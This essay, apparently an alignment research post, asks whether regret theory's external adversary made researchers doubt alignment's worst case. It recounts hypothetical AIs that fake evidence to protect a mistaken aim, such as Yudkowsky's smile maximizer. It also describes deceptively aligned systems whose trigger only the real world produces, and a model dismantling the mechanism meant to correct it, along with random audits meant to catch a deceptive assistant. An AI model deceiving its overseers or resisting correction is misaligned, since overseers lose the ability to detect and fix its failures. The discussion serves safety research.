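They compared this with two adversaries. One keeps a list of mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other does the same but also makes small random changes to them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, the agent learned the right goal with either adversary, even when only 1% of mazes were distinguishing. When the second adversary was given the highest possible reward in each maze, it succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes, down to one in 100,000.

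In practice the highest possible reward is usually unknown, so the adversary estimates it from the agent's best result so far in that maze. If an agent opens one chest out of three and has never done better, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. The adversary can therefore miss failures that the agent never overcomes. With this estimate, the second adversary did worse than random training in the environment with keys and chests.

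The adversaries' success also depended on which mazes they could build. When the original mix had no mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the second adversary prevented the learner from adopting the wrong goal only if it could create such mazes, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

These results are good evidence that a search over environments can find and correct an ordinary wrong objective. A mouse that goes to the corner fails in many similar mazes, so one failure helps the adversary find more. A deceptively aligned system is harder to find. If it misbehaves only after one particular signal, its regret is zero in every environment without that signal, so nothing guides the search toward the signal. If only the real world can produce the signal, such as a message that depends on events after training, the adversary cannot build an environment that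 contains it, and the theorem does not apply.

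## Did the external adversary make alignment's worst case seem foreign?

Researchers who prove regret bounds are used to an adversary that controls the losses and a learner that follows its update rule. In alignment's worst case, the danger comes from the trained system itself. Many machine learning researchers doubted this worst case between about 2016 and 2022. One possible explanation is that they were used to placing the adversary outside the learner, as regret analysis does.

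If this hypothesis is right, researchers trained in regret theory should have resisted alignment's worst case more than other machine learning researchers did. They should also have objected specifically that it puts the adversary in the wrong place, because a learner is only an update rule and has no aims. Doubts about whether advanced AI is near, or whether the scenario is too vague to study, would not support the hypothesis, since researchers in any subfield could have them.

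Adversarial online learning could also have made alignment's worst case seem more familiar. Regret theorists already accept that a proof must cover the most hostile case, so they might take alignment's worst case seriously more readily than researchers who judge systems by their average scores.

### An AI that maximizes smiles

The best-documented exchange on this question began with an essay on statistics. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt (2014) argued against the view that Bayesian methods, which update prior probabilities on evidence, are superior to all others. He had held that view until a few years earlier. He called every non-Bayesian method "frequentist" and considered it a myth that such methods need a correct model or independent data.

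His counterexample was online learning, which he illustrated with bets on horses, as Freund and Schapire had. He stressed that the guarantee is useful even with a billion other bettors whose results are correlated in complicated ways.

In another version, the comparator class includes every computer program. If a program of $k$ bits starts with a share $2^{-k}$ of the weight, Hedge's regret against it is at most $\sqrt{Tk\ln 2/2}$ with a suitable learning rate. For a program of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 0.019 per round after a million rounds, although no computer could track all the weights.

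Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments. He saw Bayesian reasoning as an explanation of why methods work, not a set of algorithms, so he didn't consider a successful frequentist algorithm an objection to it. He then asked how online learning would handle a self-improving AI that turns out to maximize smiles. The AI had always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it became smart enough, it realized that it should protect its mistaken aim, and it faked its evidence. Now it has nanotechnology and is about to cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky had first used this example to argue against guarantees based on an AI's past behavior, and he strongly doubted that online learning could deal with it.

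A regret bound does permit this outcome. If every decision is equally bad after the disaster, the comparators lose as much as the AI from then on, as in the example with actions A and B. So the AI's ordinary regret stays low, and only its policy regret is high.

Steinhardt called the example a very bad test, because nobody could say without a lot of hand-waving whether a method would solve it. He also doubted that the problem would arise, since an agent with roughly human abilities should be robust to changes of context. Another commenter replied that people very often make mistakes when the context changes.

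The second objection conflates competence with aims. Yudkowsky's AI copes very well with its new context, where it deceives its makers and builds nanotechnology, but the link between smiles and happiness no longer holds there. The mouse that learned to run to the corner of the maze instead of to the cheese also navigated well but had the wrong goal.

Steinhardt nevertheless tried to answer the question on Yudkowsky's terms. He suggested online learning with an extra action, "query programmer", that always reduces utility slightly, say by 0.001 units, so 10,000 queries would lose 10 units. A query is worthwhile if it removes more than a 0.1% chance of losing one unit, or more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. He added that the algorithm would need an upper bound on the regret of its other actions.

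Yudkowsky himself had a similar rough idea, in which a Bayesian AI learns what its programmers want and asks them when it is unsure, perhaps after calculating how valuable the answer would be. Both proposals assume the AI wants to know what its programmers intended. The AI in the example is trying to protect a different aim, so it would have no reason to ask.

Steinhardt then said he would rather sidestep the example and ask which assumptions could make such problems solvable. With no assumptions, moving a speck of dust might make the universe explode. He considered assuming that some computer program of limited length determines the results of the AI's actions. But for any such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until the current decision and then attaches an enormous penalty to that decision. A Bayesian would give the longer program a low prior probability, but he thought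 this only made the problem look solved.

This passage comes closest to what the hypothesis predicts. Yudkowsky had described a dangerous learner, and Steinhardt responded with a dangerous environment, in which one decision unexpectedly has terrible results. However, he did not rule out that a learner could be the adversary. He was looking for assumptions that would make any high-stakes decision tractable, which he considered an important question. Plaut and colleagues later made one such assumption, that an action the mentor considers safe is also nearly safe in similar situations.

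Yudkowsky's next reply returned to the foundations of Bayesian reasoning, and said he would change his mind only if someone refuted the theorems that support it and produced an alternative that survived the same scrutiny. One of these theorems, the Dutch book argument, shows that people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Steinhardt had compared this argument to telling a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to add checks that no subset of the trades will lose money. Most of their exchange was therefore about what a theory of reasoning should achieve, and very little was about where an adversary belongs.

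Another commenter argued, more importantly for alignment, that methods without a prior try to limit the worst-case loss over some set of possible situations, so their users have to make sure this loss is relevant to the problem. A guarantee about the number of smiles, for example, would not be relevant.

### Regret bounds in Christiano's research plan

A later discussion concerned Christiano's plan to build AI assistants that are as capable as unaligned systems but only try to help the people who operate them. Zhu describes the plan in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, and Christiano endorsed the description as a reasonable representation of his views.

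The plan alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification makes an aligned assistant more capable by having many copies work together or by running one copy for much longer. In distillation, the amplified system trains a new assistant that is stronger than the original but weaker than the amplified system.

A researcher trained in learning theory designed the plan for a new assistant that might be deceptive. The amplified system audits the assistant's decisions at random and penalizes it severely for any sign of subversion. If audits always expose deception but cover only 1% of decisions, the penalty has to be more than 99 times what the assistant would gain by deceiving its overseers undetected. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, honest explanations are probably the easiest way for an assistant to earn high rewards, but nothing guarantees that its explanations match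 its reasoning.

In the comments, Yudkowsky questioned the training process. He accepted that gradient descent has no aims of its own, but argued that if a powerful AI trains the next one, people have to establish that the trainer is aligned before they can rely on it. He also expected gradient descent to produce systems that behave strangely on some ordinary-looking inputs, and he thought a powerful optimizer would find those inputs. The hypothesis predicts that learning theorists would complain that the adversary was in the wrong place, but this complaint came from an alignment researcher and was that people were trusting the wrong part of the system.

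Christiano replied that designers could retrain a system whenever its inputs changed. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent on neural networks having a regret bound in practice. He saw a harder problem in a model that makes the mistake of dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. No later update can fix that mistake, so the designer would have to find a model that never makes it.

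Another participant wanted to know how online guarantees applied to the plan and had trouble matching the plan's parts to those in a survey of online learning.

| Part of a regret bound | Christiano's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback | The amplified system evaluates a random sample of the assistant's decisions |
| Comparator class | There is no explicit list, only whatever the model could learn to do |
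| Number of options | This depends on how hard exploration is, and can be far smaller than the number of hypotheses |
| Data | The tasks that the system really faces, which change over time |

Sampling weakens the regret bound. If the amplified system evaluates only 1% of decisions, the bound over all decisions is 100 times the bound over the evaluated ones.

The number of options caused the most confusion. The participant treated every hypothesis as a separate slot machine, which would require an exponential amount of feedback. Christiano pointed to Exp4, whose regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. With $2^{1000}$ hypotheses and ten outputs, the bound is about 0.08 per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants. A real system has far more than ten outputs, but he expected demonstrations of good answers to make exploration easier.

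The participant then suggested letting regret reach its bound during training. With 1,000 experts, the bound for Hedge with a decreasing learning rate is 2,628 after a million rounds and 2,641 after another 10,000. If regret had reached the bound after a million rounds, it could grow by at most 13 over the next 10,000, however unfamiliar the new situations were.

Christiano agreed with the logic but considered the approach extremely infeasible, because designers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the system could make. The participant pointed out that a system whose regret is 1,000 below the bound could get its next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano replied that one could run the system 1,001 times to guarantee a good result, and that this would probably still be a small part of training.

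Repeated attempts make sense for the task Christiano had in mind, testing whether another model is safe. If the tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests miss the problem, but this doesn't mean that the model being tested fails on 10% of its inputs. If the failures are independent, three tests will all miss the problem one time in a thousand. The participant objected that a tester could have a good average record and still fail on the one model that mattered. Christiano answered that about half of the tester's tasks would concern the current model, so failing on it would ruin the average.

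Repetition does not help after deployment, when each wrong answer may do harm. Christiano agreed that regret not used up in training could appear at any time after deployment, and that the system would then need new training data. He added that this is true of any machine learning system. The participant worried that people could not supply the data fast enough. Christiano thought it more likely than not that, if the plan worked at all, it could reduce the human role to small questions or eliminate it.

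Both participants in this discussion assumed that a trained system might be untrustworthy. The obstacle was learning theory, which is almost the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Christiano eventually advised against studying his intuitions in detail, because that would probably take the equivalent of a course in the subject. The discussion is evidence of a gap between the two fields, but it does not show theorists rejecting alignment's worst case.

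### Learning theorists who work on alignment

Christiano's career is also evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then worked on alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Elad Hazan, who wrote a textbook on online convex optimization, helped apply regret minimization to debate. UK AISI's Alignment Project includes learning theory among its research areas and invites work on models of training that might help prevent adversarial behavior or collusion.

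Alignment researchers have also extended regret theory. At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy presented regret bounds for environments that the learner can model only in part. Many earlier results assume either that one of the learner's models describes the environment completely or that an adversary can choose any losses within a given range. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest to an adversary.

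For example, suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and option B does so with a probability between 0.2 and 1. An adversary picks the exact probabilities in each round. Option A guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 and option B only 0.2, so the benchmark is 0.6 per round. A learner that starts without knowing these ranges has low regret if its average reward is close to 0.6 or higher. This is true even if the adversary makes B give the reward in every round, because the model didn't guarantee that B would.

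The adversary in this framework is still part of the environment, so the framework does not cover a neural network that learned its aims in training. Appel and Kosoy's work shows that researchers can worry about misaligned AI and still find it useful to keep the adversary outside the learner.

These examples cannot rule out a weaker effect, because they include only learning theorists who were not put off alignment. If training in regret theory halved the share of researchers who take up alignment, from 10% to 5%, a community of 1,000 theorists would still produce 50 alignment researchers, and their careers would look just like Christiano's.

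### Other explanations for the doubts

Researchers could have doubted alignment's worst case for several reasons that have nothing to do with regret theory.

| Possible cause | Who should doubt most | Likely objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adversary's place in regret theory | Researchers trained in that theory | An update rule has no aims |
| Benchmark culture | Researchers who judge progress by test scores | Nobody can measure this |
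| Long timelines | Researchers who expect advanced AI to be far away | It is too early to worry |
| Disbelief in learned aims | Researchers who see models as tools for prediction | A system only does what training rewards |

Steinhardt's objections to the smile example fit the other explanations better. Any researcher who wants well-defined problems could share his complaint about hand-waving, including one who relies on benchmarks. His claim that a capable agent would be robust to new contexts is closest to the explanation that researchers didn't believe a system would learn the wrong aims. One person's comments are weak evidence about a whole field, but the hypothesis should fit researchers like him best.

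If benchmark culture or long timelines explain the doubts, the doubts should have changed over time. If researchers mainly wanted measurements, experiments in which agents learn the wrong goal should have persuaded many of them. In 2019, researchers who wanted data had little to examine, because Hubinger and colleagues could offer only hypothetical examples of deceptive alignment. If long timelines were the main reason, doubts should have faded in every subfield as systems became more capable. If regret theory contributed, there should instead be a lasting difference in doubt between theorists and everyone else.

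When researchers object that learners have no aims, it is harder to tell whether regret theory influenced them, because they could reach that view just by thinking of a trained network as a complicated formula. Only a comparison between researchers with and without a background in regret theory could show whether the theory makes the view more common.

The external adversary in regret theory could not explain much of the doubt about alignment's worst case, because most machine learning researchers do not work on regret bounds. Most of the field learned to work in the batch setting, which has no adversary. If 5% of researchers work on regret bounds, all of them doubt alignment's worst case because of their training, and half of all other researchers doubt it for other reasons, then 52.5% of researchers doubt it, compared with 50% if the theory had no effect.

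A survey testing whether theorists differ from their colleagues would need almost 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 40% doubters in one and 50% in the other. Long interviews, like those Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022, are better suited to finding out why people have doubts. Interviewers would have to ask about alignment's worst case without suggesting reasons to reject it, and record whether anyone objected to where it places the adversary. Even 30 interviews could be informative. If 10% of regret theorists would raise this objection unprompted, there is only about a 4% chance that none of the 30 would.
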